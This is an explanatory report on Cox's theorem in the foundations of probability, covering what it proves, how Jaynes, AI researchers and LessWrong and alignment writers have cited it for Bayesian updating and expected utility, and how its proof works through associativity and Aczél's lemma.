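# Cox's theorem and the claim that ideal agents must be Bayesian

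## What is Cox's theorem, and what is it said to show?

Cox's theorem is a result in the foundations of probability that the American physicist Richard T. Cox published in 1946. It concerns reasoners who use numbers to rate how plausible statements are. If the ratings meet a short list of conditions, most of which look like common sense, they are probabilities or become probabilities after a change of scale. Another physicist, E. T. Jaynes, built a general account of scientific reasoning on the theorem. Writers on rationality and on the safety of advanced AI learned of it through his work, and some cite it as showing that any ideal reasoner must be "Bayesian", a word that covers several different claims.

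### A forecast and an umbrella

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number. Suppose a walker's credence in rain is 0.3 before she hears a forecast. Credences are probabilities when they satisfy three axioms: no credence is negative; a proposition that must be true, such as "either it will rain or it won't", has credence 1; and if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate credences. Someone whose credences satisfy these axioms is probabilistically coherent. To be coherent, the walker must have a credence of 0.7 that it won't rain.

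She also has views about the local forecaster. If it is going to rain, she gives a probability of 0.7 to his predicting rain; if it is going to stay dry, 0.2. These are conditional probabilities. The notation P(A | B) stands for the probability of A on the supposition that B is true, and the product rule ties such numbers to the rest:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | A and C)

Here C is her background information. Her credence that it will rain and the forecaster will predict it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and multiplying in the same way gives her credences for the other three cases.

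| | He predicts rain | He predicts a dry day |
|---|---|---|
| It rains | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| It stays dry | 0.14 | 0.56 |

Now he predicts rain. The walker updates by conditionalization, the rule that on learning E, one replaces one's old credences with those same credences conditional on E. The right-hand column drops to 0, and she scales up the left-hand column in proportion until it sums to 1, which gives 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for a dry day. The 0.3 she started from was her prior, the probability she held before the evidence. A Bayesian reasoner is one whose credences are probabilities and who updates them by conditionalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists these as two norms, Probabilism and the Principle of Conditionalization, and a person can satisfy the first while violating the second.

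To decide whether to take the umbrella, the walker also needs utilities, numbers that measure how strongly she prefers one outcome to another. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through this choice with the probability of rain at 0.6. Suppose getting wet is worth 0 to her, staying dry but carrying an umbrella 5, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. (At her earlier credence of 0.3, leaving it would have come to 7.) If the three outcomes are instead worth 2, 4 and 8 to her, her credence and her ranking of the outcomes are unchanged, but taking the umbrella comes to 4 and leaving it to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8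 = 4.4, so she should leave it.

### What Cox proved, and why he wanted it

Cox (1946) announced the theorem in *Probability, Frequency, and Reasonable Expectation*. Informally, suppose a reasoner assigns to each proposition V, given background information U, a real number Bel(V|U), with higher numbers for greater plausibility. Bel is called a plausibility function, and it need not be a probability function. Suppose also that logically equivalent propositions get the same number, that the number for "not A" depends only on the number for A, and that the number for "A and B" depends only on the number for A and the number for B given A. Then, under some further technical conditions that the proof needs, some one-to-one rescaling of the numbers turns Bel into a probability function.

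Because of the clause about scale, the theorem rules out only reasoners whose numbers cannot be converted into probabilities on any scale. In *The Algebra of Probable Inference*, the short book that grew out of his article, Cox (1961) compared choosing a scale to choosing how to state the pitch of a staircase, which a builder can give as an angle or as the ratio of rise to run. Suppose the walker reports the squares of her credences, 0.09 for rain and 0.49 for a dry day. These do not sum to 1, so they are not probabilities. They still obey the product rule, since 0.09 × 0.49 is the square of 0.21, and the theorem allows them because taking square roots recovers the probabilities.

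Cox wanted to derive the rules of probability without their usual foundation in frequencies. On the frequentist view, which Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, describes as the orthodox one in statistics, a probability is a long-run frequency in repeatable events. Tomorrow's weather happens only once, so a frequentist may ask why rules for frequencies should govern a person's confidence about it. Van Horn presents Cox's theorem as the answer, because it derives the same rules from properties that one might want in any system of plausible reasoning, without referring to repetition.

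In his book, Cox responded to the nineteenth-century logician John Venn, who had listed the ways people reach uncertain conclusions (induction, analogy, testimony, memory, long calculations, conflicting arguments) and doubted that one set of laws covered them all. Cox looked for what they had in common. A long run of luck at dice is less probable than a short one, because any throw may end it. A longer bank statement is more likely to have a wrong final balance, because one adding error makes the later balances wrong too. Sir John Mandeville reported in his *Travels* that Noah's Ark was still visible on Mount Ararat. For his word to make that probable, he must have been writing from memory rather than imagination, his memory must have been sound, and he or his informants must really have seen the Ark. In each case, the plausibility of the whole depends on the plausibility of the first step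 and the plausibility of the next step given the first. That is one of Cox's two axioms. The other is that the probability of a conclusion on given evidence determines the probability of its denial on the same evidence. From these axioms and the ordinary algebra of "and", "or" and "not", he derived the product rule and the rule that the probabilities of a proposition and its denial sum to 1.

The Dutch book argument is a better-known route to the same rules. In it, a bettor whose credences break the axioms regards as fair a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls this a "pragmatic self-defeat test". Cox's argument doesn't involve bets, so the only objection it gives to a reasoner whose plausibilities aren't probabilities is that she has broken one of his conditions.

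Cox was modest about what the rules deliver in practice. He wrote that estimating a probability is usually more like measuring a trail of smoke than counting children in a playground, because the quantity itself is imprecise, however carefully it is measured. In his example, someone remarks that at least three rivals are likelier than a political candidate to win the nomination, and that even if the candidate wins it, he has no better than an even chance of election. The remark gives no precise probability, but it implies that his chance of nomination is below 1/4 and his chance of election if nominated is at most 1/2, so the product rule puts his chance of office below 1/8. Cox's rules constrain how such judgments fit together but do not supply the judgments themselves.

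### Jaynes's robot

Jaynes gave the theorem much more importance. In the preface to *Probability Theory* (1995), he bases his claim that there is only one right set of rules for inference on the work of Cox and the mathematician George Pólya. Pólya had collected qualitative patterns of plausible reasoning, such as this one: if A implies B, and B turns out to be true, then A becomes more plausible. For example, rain by ten o'clock implies clouds before ten, so if clouds arrive at a quarter to ten, rain becomes more likely, though not certain. Pólya's patterns give only the direction of such a change, and Jaynes thought Cox's theorem supplied its size.

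To keep human psychology out of the matter, Jaynes set out to design the brain of an imaginary robot that would reason plausibly. The robot had to meet three requirements, which he called desiderata because they state goals rather than assert facts.

1. The robot represents degrees of plausibility by real numbers.
2. Its reasoning agrees qualitatively with common sense, in the way Pólya's patterns do.
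3. It reasons consistently. Jaynes meant three things by this: if it can reach a conclusion by more than one route, every route gives the same result; it takes all its relevant evidence into account; and it assigns the same plausibilities whenever its state of knowledge is the same.

He claimed that these conditions "uniquely determine the rules by which our robot must reason", and those rules are the rules of probability theory. Elsewhere in the book he calls them "the unique consistent rules for conducting inference" of any kind. In this report, "strong Bayesianism" means the view that probability theory is the only consistent system for reasoning under uncertainty.

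Jaynes claims here that the rules for deriving some plausibilities from others are unique. Two robots can follow the same rules and still disagree about the rain if they start from different priors. If a second walker shares the first one's opinion of the forecaster but starts from a prior of 0.6, her probability of rain rises to 0.84 after the prediction. Jaynes also wanted to remove this kind of disagreement, and his demand that equal knowledge should yield equal plausibilities is a step toward that, but it goes beyond the rules for combining numbers.

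In *Probability Theory*, Jaynes also makes the claim in a weaker and a stronger form. When he introduces the robot, he says that readers who find no resemblance between its reasoning and their own are free to reject it and design another, and he denies that he is asserting anything about actual human minds. In the preface, he says that any rules that conflict with his violate a "nearly inescapable" requirement of rationality. A theorem can establish the weaker form, because it is conditional on accepting the desiderata. The stronger form requires the desiderata to bind everyone who reasons, and showing that takes an argument about the desiderata themselves. Baierlein (2004), a physicist who admired both Cox and Jaynes and reviewed the book warmly for *Physics Today*, still advised readers not to accept all of Jaynes's claims at face value.

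"Cox's theorem" now refers to a family of results. Van Horn notes that later authors had to spell out requirements that Cox's article left implicit, and that they replaced others with weaker ones. *Rigorizing and Extending Cox–Jaynes* (2015) describes the work on rigorous foundations for this approach as still incomplete and proposes a new set of axioms.

### Three claims under one name

People who cite the theorem for the conclusion that ideal agents are Bayesian may have any of these in mind:

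1. A coherent reasoner has credences that are probabilities.
2. A coherent reasoner is a Bayesian reasoner, with priors that it updates by conditionalization.
3. A coherent reasoner chooses so as to maximise expected utility.

Each needs its own argument, because a person can have probabilities without conditionalizing, and can do both without maximising expected utility.

Suppose the walker hears the forecaster predict rain and moves to a credence of 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for a dry day. Her credences summed to 1 before and still do, and she has not broken a probability axiom at any moment. But her earlier credence in rain, conditional on that forecast, was 0.6, and showing that she was wrong to depart from it requires a principle about how credences at different times should be related. Jaynes hardly discusses the need for such a principle when he sets up his robot, because he builds one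 into the design. The robot must revise its plausibilities whenever new evidence comes in, and he introduces the symbol A|B as the plausibility of A when the robot's makers have told it that B is true. A reader who accepts this notation has already accepted much of the updating rule.

Or suppose she conditionalizes correctly, arrives at 0.6, and values the three outcomes at 2, 4 and 8, but takes the umbrella because she always chooses the option with the least bad worst outcome. Her credences are faultless, yet taking the umbrella has a utility of 4, while leaving it had an expected utility of 4.4. This single choice is weak evidence that she isn't maximising expected utility, since an observer could always assign her utilities of 0, 5 and 10, which would make taking the umbrella the maximising choice. An argument that she ought to be a maximiser therefore has to address her preferences across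 many gambles at once. Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of rational choice, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four major challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Only imprecise probabilities fall within Cox's subject, so a proof that credences are probabilities doesn't resolve the other three.

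Jaynes himself separated belief from choice. He observed that a person's attitude to a proposition has many "coordinates", including how plausible, desirable, important or amusing it is. His robot assesses only plausibility. It has no preferences, so it has nothing to maximise. Jaynes does not introduce decision theory until chapter 13, which includes a section titled "Decision Theory is not Fundamental".

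Expected utility also appears among the reasons given for accepting the theorem's premises. Van Horn, defending the requirement that a single number represent each plausibility, points out that theories using a pair of numbers lack the simple and widely used principle of maximising expected utility. That has some force as a practical reason for preferring one number to two. But anyone who accepts the premise for that reason cannot then cite the theorem as independent evidence that rational agents maximise expected utility.

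## What do rationalist and alignment writers say about the theorem?

AI researchers began citing Cox's theorem about twenty years before writers on rationality did. They cited it mainly for the first of the three claims, that a coherent reasoner's credences are probabilities. Later writers have also used it to support Bayesian updating and expected utility, and some of their arguments depend on it much more than others.

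### The quarrel over uncertainty in 1980s AI

In the 1980s, AI researchers disagreed about whether programs should represent uncertain information with probabilities or with one of several newer schemes. Cheeseman, in *In Defense of Probability* (1985), argued that the alternatives were unnecessary, since "probability is all that is needed". Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz, in *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning* (1986), introduced their colleagues to Cox's result, which was decades old but, they wrote, had "remained obscure". They used it to identify where other systems depart from probability theory. If every system that meets Cox's conditions is probability theory on some scale, then a system that can't be converted into probability theory must break at least one condition, and a researcher can ask which. Dempster–Shafer theory, for instance, describes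 the support for a proposition with a pair of numbers, so it breaks the condition that each plausibility is a single number. This identifies the disagreement without settling it, so someone who prefers pairs of numbers can accept the argument.

Cheeseman went further in 1988, calling the theorem the "strongest argument for use of standard (Bayesian) probability theory", as quoted in Halpern (2011), *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*. Heckerman used the theorem that year as the basis for a set of axioms about belief update, a step toward the second claim. Greiner (1988), in *Against the Unjustified Use of Probabilities*, criticised Cheeseman's article *An Inquiry into Computer Understanding*. Halpern, who had found a finite counterexample to the theorem, advised AI researchers to take arguments of this kind "with a grain of salt".

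Davis (2013), a computer scientist at New York University, raises a different objection in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, which responds to statements like Jacobs and Kruschke's (2011) that probability theory provides "an optimal calculus" for uncertain information. He uses "Cox's theorem" as a label for a group of results that includes the Dutch book argument. He accepts their premises for the sake of argument and asks how much they add to the case for probabilistic models in AI. His answer is "only very moderately", and he thinks they give researchers no reason at all to avoid other kinds of model.

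One of Davis's reasons is that the proofs establish only that some probabilistic model exists. A model of *k* propositions can need up to 2^*k* − 1 numbers, which is too many to estimate when *k* is large. Davis imagines a job applicant who sits an exam of ten questions with a pass mark of five. Employers hire 90% of those who pass and reject 90% of those who fail. Alice, who is not a probabilist, writes a program that predicts an offer whenever the score is five or more, and it is right 90% of the time. Bob builds a standard probabilistic network with 1,024 numbers to estimate, for which he needs about a million examples. Adding "with probability 0.9" would turn Alice's rule into a probabilistic model, but it wouldn't help her.

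Davis also argues that the axioms permit far too much. Suppose an experimenter shows people photographs of male Roman Catholic priests and asks how likely it is that all 400,000 priests in the world are male. A sensible subject who doesn't know the answer might start with a credence of 0.1 that all are male, 0.1 that all are female, and the remaining 0.8 spread evenly over the proportions in between. After eleven photographs, her credence that all are male is 0.6. Another subject treats the sex of each priest as a separate coin toss. He learns nothing about the other priests from the photographs, so his credence that all are male stays practically at zero until he has seen nearly every one. Both subjects have probabilities and conditionalize. The second subject's prior is absurd for priests, but it would be about right if the photographs showed babies born in Brazil last year. He concludes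 that someone who mixed up the two priors would be more irrational, in the ordinary sense of the word, than people who break a probability axiom in a psychologist's experiment.

Davis's argument applies to anyone who cites the theorem as a reason to expect better results, but not to Horvitz and colleagues, who used it to compare formalisms. He accepts that when a domain has a well-grounded probabilistic model, applying the rules of probability to that model will generally work better than any other way of manipulating its numbers. But he objects to the word "optimal", because a reasoner who breaks the conditions of these proofs is irrational by their standard, which is not the same as performing worse.

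### Probability as law

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and the founder of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, took his view of probability from Jaynes. He has recalled meeting it there as "The Rules, inviolable on pain of paradox", a phrase that Masrani (2021), in *The Credence Assumption*, quotes in order to attack it. Yudkowsky names Cox twice in an essay of January 2008. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Beautiful Probability*, starts from an example of Jaynes's. Two medical researchers each treat 100 patients and cure 70. One had decided in advance to stop at 100. The other had meant to go on until the data showed a cure rate definitely above 60%. Traditional statistical methods can give the two experiments different verdicts. Yudkowsky objects that the researchers' private intentions have no effect on how likely each possible cure rate made these data, so the evidence must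 be the same. (In both experiments the data favour a true cure rate of 70% over one of 60% by nearly 9 to 1.)

He then asks why anyone should expect reasoning to be so tidy. Part of his answer is Cox's theorem, which shows that every way of representing uncertainty that meets certain constraints "has to map onto probability theory". This is an accurate one-sentence summary, though it doesn't name the constraints. When he mentions the theorem again, he argues that since whatever obeys Cox's axioms must map onto probabilities, "anything that is not Bayesian must fail one of the coherency tests", which exposes a person to Dutch books. The essay ends with a sentence that readers often quote: "Bayesian theorems are elegant, coherent, optimal, and provably unique because they are laws."

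The reversal is valid if "not Bayesian" means "has plausibilities that can't be rescaled into probabilities". Yudkowsky needs a broader meaning, because his opening example is about how much two people should change their beliefs after seeing data. That depends on the second claim, conditionalization. The walker who jumped to 0.9 after the forecast satisfied the first claim but not the second.

Meeting Cox's conditions doesn't protect an agent from Dutch books either, though Yudkowsky writes as if it did. The walker who reports the squares of her credences, 0.09 for rain and 0.49 for a dry day, meets all of the conditions. But if she treats those numbers as fair prices, she will sell for 9 cents a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and for 49 cents a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. She collects 58 cents and is certain to pay out a dollar.

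Much of *Beautiful Probability* concerns a different objection, that exact Bayesian calculation is often impossible. Yudkowsky replies that nobody can put a Carnot engine, the most efficient heat engine thermodynamics allows, in a car, but real engines still obey the laws that set its efficiency. Similarly, he argues, any approximate method works to the extent that it approximates the ideal Bayesian calculation. Ordinary linear regression, for example, gives the same answer as Bayesian inference with a uniform prior and normally distributed errors. This answers Davis's exam example, since Yudkowsky can say that Alice's quick rule works because it is close to the Bayesian answer.

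The priests are a harder case for Yudkowsky. A subject with the coin-toss prior does the Bayesian calculation perfectly but learns almost nothing, and would do better by crudely generalising from a dozen cases. Yudkowsky anticipates cases like this, writing that a rival method can beat the exact calculation only if it contains knowledge, perhaps as disguised prior information, that the calculation lacks. If he is right, the calculation is still best only relative to a good prior, and Cox's theorem doesn't show which priors are good. Given its conditions, the theorem supports the words "provably unique" in his last sentence, but "optimal" needs some other argument.

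Masrani thinks all such talk of laws depends on Cox's theorem, and in particular on its assumption that a single number can represent each belief. This overstates how much Yudkowsky relies on the theorem. The Dutch book argument doesn't use it, so a critic who rejects one of Cox's conditions still has to argue separately against the prices the bettor is assumed to set.

Kevin Van Horn, who published a guide to the theorem in 2003, relies on it for more than Yudkowsky does. In his LessWrong post *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic* (2017), he defends strong Bayesianism directly from the theorem. He writes that frequentist statistics is fine for questions about the frequency of repeated events, but that most researchers want to know what they can conclude and how confidently, and for that "Bayesian statistics is the right tool, according to Cox's Theorem". This combines the first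 claim with the second, because Bayesian statistics includes priors and updating as well as probabilities. Van Horn is also unusually open about the theorem's assumptions. He lists them, including the technical one that the plausibilities in use must come arbitrarily close to every combination of values, and warns that even his list is simplified. Although he relies on Cox's result more than the other writers do, he thought the case for strong Bayesianism needed strengthening, and he wrote the post to announce a new uniqueness theorem of his own with different premises.

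(The label has a second use. *Against strong bayesianism*, another LessWrong post, attacks under that name the view that Bayesianism defines an ideal of rationality which should shape how people think about less capable agents. Its author doubts that the ideal helps much in thinking about either human reasoning or artificial general intelligence. A person could accept Jaynes's view about consistent rules and share that doubt.)

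A few weeks before Van Horn's post, tristanm (2017) argued in *One-Magisterium Bayes* for a single framework, against "toolbox" thinkers, who choose different methods for different problems. When a reader accused him of accepting the framework because he wanted objectivity to be possible, tristanm compared his reasoning to that of Cox, who also began with a list of desiderata and then found the rules that satisfied them. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't answer the reader's complaint, because only people who accept Cox's desiderata have to accept his rules. tristanm conceded that whether such starting points are true is a separate question.

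In the same discussion, a reader called cousin_it argued that if one separates Bayesian probability from decision theory, only self-consistency justifies it, and one can no longer say that all correct reasoning must approximate it. Van Horn disagreed, asking, "Haven't you heard of Cox's Theorem?" The theorem does support probability without appealing to decisions, but it does so by deriving probability from certain consistency conditions, and cousin_it had already granted self-consistency. Also, cousin_it had in mind a reasoner who hasn't yet noticed that two statements are logically equivalent, as is true of every real reasoner for some mathematics. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because Cox requires logically equivalent propositions to have equal plausibility. A third participant, MrMind, retreated to the narrower thesis that correct *inference* must approximate Bayes, and counted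 inventing hypotheses as another part of reasoning.

Critics of this tradition often describe the theorem as its foundation. In *Probability theory does not extend logic*, on his site Meaningness, David Chapman says it is a misunderstanding to think Cox proved that probability theory extends logic, because modern logic can express complex relationships that Cox's framework leaves out. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a post from 2025, uses "coherence" to mean always updating by conditioning, and reports that people usually defend it with Cox's theorem or the Dutch book results. This is the plainest form of the second claim, which Cox's theorem alone doesn't establish.

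### A theorem about belief in a case for expected utility

The third claim matters most to writers on AI safety. Yudkowsky wrote *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) for Arbital, a site of explanatory articles, and later published it on LessWrong. It begins with a reader's reasonable doubt about whether a very advanced AI would use probabilities or maximise expected utility, since nobody has seen one. Yudkowsky answers with a series of small stories. In one, a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He pays a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. He ends up with the slice he started with and a penny less. His strategy is dominated, meaning that an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

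Other stories concern a hospital administrator who must spend a budget to save lives, and someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. Yudkowsky generalizes from these stories that an agent who isn't visibly defeating itself will look to an observer as if it had consistent probabilities and utilities.

Yudkowsky mentions Cox only at the end of the article, where he says that his stories are not the "professional-grade coherence theorems", such as "Cox's Theorem" and "the complete class theorem". He compares these theorems to spotlights that all shine on one mathematical structure, and he calls expected utility "the only structure that has this great big family of discovered theorems" behind it. For an agent's choices under uncertainty, he names the complete class theorem, a result of the statistician Abraham Wald, as "the real argument", and admits that he doesn't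 know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. Deleting Cox's name would not change any of the article's arguments. It adds one more theorem to the family, but Cox's theorem contains nothing about preferences, so whether the family jointly supports expected utility depends on the other theorems.

Yudkowsky's summary of Cox's premises is also odd. He says that if seeing evidence A and then B leaves you in the same state of belief as seeing B and then A, "plus some other assumptions", your beliefs correspond to probabilities. Few people would want to reject the condition about order, and Dempster–Shafer theory's rule for combining independent pieces of evidence also gives the same result in either order. The theorem therefore needs the unnamed assumptions to exclude Dempster–Shafer theory. A reader who knew the theorem only from this summary couldn't tell why it excludes that theory, or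 what a supporter of the theory would dispute.

The same summary appears in Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a reference page that lists Cox's theorem with the complete class theorem, the Dutch book arguments and the expected utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The page defines a coherence theorem as one showing that an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be consistent in some way "or else penalty Y happens". Cox's theorem involves no penalty, so the page includes it under a second class of theorems, which map anything with certain coherence properties onto a mathematical structure. Cox's theorem does fit this class, since a person who thinks in odds, and would express a credence of 0.6 as odds of 3 to 2, can convert them into probabilities. But the page files the list under "Expected utility formalism" and explains its relevance by saying that a very advanced AI, once some process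 has removed its visible self-defeating behaviour, will probably look to people as if it had a consistent utility function. The page thus presents a theorem about the first claim as a reason for the third, without an argument connecting the two.

The page is a stub with a note asking somebody to fill it out, so it would be unfair to treat it as anyone's considered case. The philosopher Elliott Thornley provides better evidence of the theorem's role in the alignment literature. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he argues that none of the usual theorems shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else pursue dominated strategies. An appendix reproduces about two dozen passages from papers and posts that he thinks wrongly claim otherwise. Only the conclusion of Yudkowsky's article and the Arbital list mention Cox. Most of the others refer to losing money, to exploitation,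 or to the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The collection is not exhaustive, but it suggests that alignment writers who argue for expected utility seldom rely on Cox.

### Writers who ask less of it

The usual short summary of the theorem on LessWrong is more careful than any of this. It presents the theorem, alongside the Dutch book argument, as one argument for treating probability theory as a standard for reasoning, which is only the first claim.

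A writer defending expected-utility maximisation in 2022 argued for probabilities and utilities separately, and used Cox's theorem only for probabilities. He found its main conditions natural. For example, the plausibility that a politician wins an election and his wife becomes vice president seems to depend on how plausible the win is and how plausible her appointment is given the win. He was less sure why plausibilities should be real numbers, noted that several published versions of the theorem have problems, and said the proof was still a "black box" to him. He still counted the theorem as a substantive point in favour of probabilities, because its premises concern what a plausibility depends on and don't simply restate the probability axioms. He also saw a trade-off with the Dutch book argument. A person can escape a Dutch book by refusing to bet, but she can't avoid Cox's theorem that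 way. However, the theorem is more open to the objection that she has no reason to care about its conditions.

This is about as far as a reader who hasn't checked the proof can reasonably rely on the theorem. It is one consideration among several here, and the defence of expected utility doesn't depend on it.

Others on LessWrong say they would also keep their views if the theorem were false. When someone asked in 2021 what that would mean for the community's outlook, one member compared it to asking a Christian whether Christianity is dead if the ontological argument, which tries to prove God's existence from the definition of God, is invalid. Few Christians believe because of that argument, and he thought most Bayesians on the site had likewise not been persuaded by Cox. His own reasons were practical: people should hold most opinions with some uncertainty, probabilities are one way to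 express it, there are known rules for revising them, and nobody has found a clearly better general method. He had also looked at the theorem's known flaws and thought they could be repaired.

This is one member's impression of why people on LessWrong believe what they do, and Van Horn is a clear exception. But it fits how some members use the theorem's name. One essayist there called a version of the Dutch book argument "Cox's theorem" and changed the label after a reader objected, and the correction did not affect his argument.

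The practical reasons also support a weaker conclusion than the one Yudkowsky drew in 2008. Someone who uses probabilities because no better method is known should switch if a better one turns up. Yudkowsky ruled that out, writing that anyone who can do the exact Bayesian calculation with all the available knowledge "will never find a statistical method that yields a better answer". That claim needs a proof that excludes even methods nobody has thought of yet, and a uniqueness theorem such as Cox's can exclude only methods that meet its conditions.

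## What does the theorem assume, and how does the proof work?

The proof of Cox's theorem shows that his conditions on "not" and "and", together with ordinary logic, leave a reasoner very little freedom in how she combines plausibilities, if she has enough different ones for logic to constrain.

### Two unknown functions

One can treat a proposition as the set of situations in which it is true. Let W be the set of all the situations a reasoner considers. For the walker, W has four members, one for each cell of her table of weather and forecasts, and "it rains" is the set of the two cells in the top row. "And" then means the overlap of two sets. Logically equivalent propositions are the same set, so they automatically have the same plausibility. Bel assigns a real number Bel(V|U) to every pair of sets V and U drawn from W, except that U must have at least one member, because nobody can reason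 from a contradiction. (Cox excluded only contradictions here. Supposing something merely false is legitimate and often useful.)

The two central conditions, as Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, writes them, are that there are functions S and F such that

Bel(not V | U) = S(Bel(V | U))

Bel(V and V′ | U) = F(Bel(V′ | V and U), Bel(V | U))

If Bel is a probability function, then S(x) = 1 − x and F(x, y) = x × y, and the second line is the product rule. Cox assumed that a single S works for every proposition and a single F for every pair, but he didn't assume these formulas. He then asked what S and F could be.

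Even this assumption excludes some reasoners. Suppose the walker gives 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to a dry day, but 0.6 to her train being late and 0.4 to it being on time. No function S can take 0.6 to both 0.5 and 0.4. Changing the scale wouldn't help, because both pairs could sum to 1 only if 0.5 and 0.4 became the same number.

One of F's inputs is a conditional plausibility, because the separate plausibilities of two propositions don't determine the plausibility of their conjunction. Suppose heads and tails are equally plausible on a single coin toss. If only the separate plausibilities mattered, "heads and heads" would be as plausible as "heads and tails", but the first just means heads and the second is impossible. Jaynes gives the example of a stranger's eyes. A blue left eye is quite plausible, and so is a brown right eye, but hardly anyone has both. Van Horn considers nine candidate sets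 of inputs for F and rules out five with similar arguments. The remaining four all contain Cox's two inputs, and three add others. Van Horn admits that he has no decisive argument against the additions, and keeps Cox's pair because it is intuitive and the simplest.

### Two routes to the same plausibility

The proof starts from a chain of four nested sets, in which U1 contains U2, U2 contains U3, and U3 contains U4. For the walker, let U1 be everything that might happen tomorrow, U2 the situations in which it is cloudy, U3 those in which it rains, and U4 those in which it rains all day. Three plausibilities link the neighbours in this chain:

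x = Bel(U4|U3), for rain all day, given that it rains

y = Bel(U3|U2), for rain, given cloud

z = Bel(U2|U1), for cloud

She wants the plausibility of rain all day, Bel(U4|U1), and can reach it by two routes. She can combine y and z to get the plausibility of rain, F(y, z), and then bring in x. Or she can combine x and y to get the plausibility of all-day rain given cloud, F(x, y), and then bring in z. Both routes end at the same proposition on the same background information, and Bel gives that proposition only one number, so

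F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z)

This is associativity, the property that lets people write 2 × 3 × 4 without brackets. If x, y and z are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, multiplication gives 0.06 by either route. Averaging isn't associative, so a walker who averaged to find the plausibility of a conjunction would get 0.375 by the first route and 0.475 by the second.

So far, the argument has used only logic and the condition on "and". But it establishes the equation only for numbers x, y and z that are the plausibilities along some chain of sets. Halpern calls these constrained triples. A set W with four members has 544 chains of the required kind, including those in which neighbouring sets coincide. For the walker, then, the argument establishes associativity at no more than 544 of the infinitely many points in the cube, and it does not show how F behaves at the others.

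The rest of the proof requires associativity for *all* values of x, y and z. Versions of the theorem differ mainly in how they establish this.

In a 1994 book, the logician Jeff Paris used the density assumption, which requires the constrained triples to come arbitrarily close to every point in the cube. If F is also continuous, both sides of the equation are continuous in x, y and z. Two continuous functions that agree at points arbitrarily close to every point must agree everywhere, so the equation holds for all values, not only those that occur. However, the density assumption requires W to be infinite. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, point out that this excludes even the roll of two fair dice.

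Cox assumed that F is associative everywhere. Halpern originally wrote that Cox, like later authors, had overlooked the gap. Paul Snow then showed him that Cox had noticed it in 1946 and filled it with an explicit assumption. Halpern accepted the correction but thought the assumption made the theorem, if anything, less attractive. Any function that is associative everywhere and smooth enough is multiplication on some scale, whether or not it has anything to do with plausibility, so the assumption already contains much of the conclusion. Without density or a substitute for it, the theorem can fail, as Halpern's finite counterexample shows.

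### Multiplication in disguise

The step from associativity to multiplication is a lemma of the mathematician János Aczél. Suppose that F takes any two numbers from an interval (above some number a, and up to and including some number b) and returns a number in the same interval. Suppose also that it is continuous, strictly increasing in both inputs, and associative throughout. Then there is a continuous, strictly increasing function g such that

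g(F(x, y)) = g(x) + g(y)

In other words, F is addition on another scale. For example, the logarithm turns multiplication into addition, because log(xy) = log x + log y. By Aczél's lemma, every operation that meets the lemma's conditions has a rescaling that turns it into addition.

Counting gives a rough idea of why it is true. Let u be the plausibility that a fair coin lands heads. Then F(u, u) is the plausibility of two heads in a row, and combining that with u again gives three. Because F is associative, the brackets don't matter, so "n copies of u" is a single definite number. Combining m copies with n copies gives m + n copies. If g records the number of copies, F has become addition. (The counts need a minus sign, since more heads in a row are less plausible and g has to increase.)

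Because F is continuous, there is a plausibility v with F(v, v) = u, which counts as half a copy of u. Other fractions work the same way. F must also be strictly increasing so that each added copy of u changes the result. The minimum function is continuous and associative, but it fails this requirement because combining any number of copies of u gives u.

According to Jaynes, mathematicians have studied the associativity equation since Abel in 1826, and Aczél's proof takes eleven pages. *The Cox Theorem* says the step is a result of topological semigroup theory, which studies associative operations on continuous ranges of values, and that the complete proof isn't simple even if one assumes continuity.

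Cox's own route is much shorter because he assumed that F has derivatives. In his 1961 book, Cox differentiates the associativity equation and considers a ratio, G(x, y), which compares how fast F changes with its second input and with its first. He finds that the product G(x, y) × G(y, z) cannot depend on y. This happens only if G(x, y) has the form aH(x)/H(y), with a constant a and some function H, so that the two occurrences of H(y) cancel. Integrating then gives a function P with

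C × P(F(y, z)) = P(y) × P(z)

after a further substitution shows that a must be 1. The logarithm of P corresponds to Aczél's g. The constant C is the value that stands for certainty, and Cox leaves it to convenience. A person who says "three chances in ten" has set it at 10, and a person who is "95 per cent certain" has set it at 100. His calculation also makes the gap in the argument easy to see, because nobody can differentiate an equation that is known to hold only at 544 separate points.

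The lemma gives addition, and exponentials turn addition back into multiplication. Let w(x) = e^g(x), and write w(V|U) for w applied to Bel(V|U). The condition on "and" becomes

w(V and V′ | U) = w(V′ | V and U) × w(V | U)

which is the product rule. Van Horn calls these rescaled numbers "proto-probabilities". Certainty must have the value 1, because adding "either it will rain or it won't" to a proposition leaves its plausibility unchanged. Impossibility must have the value 0. If it were 0.2, the density assumption would supply two propositions with values of about 0.4, the second conditional on the first, and their conjunction would come to about 0.16. It would be less plausible than something impossible.

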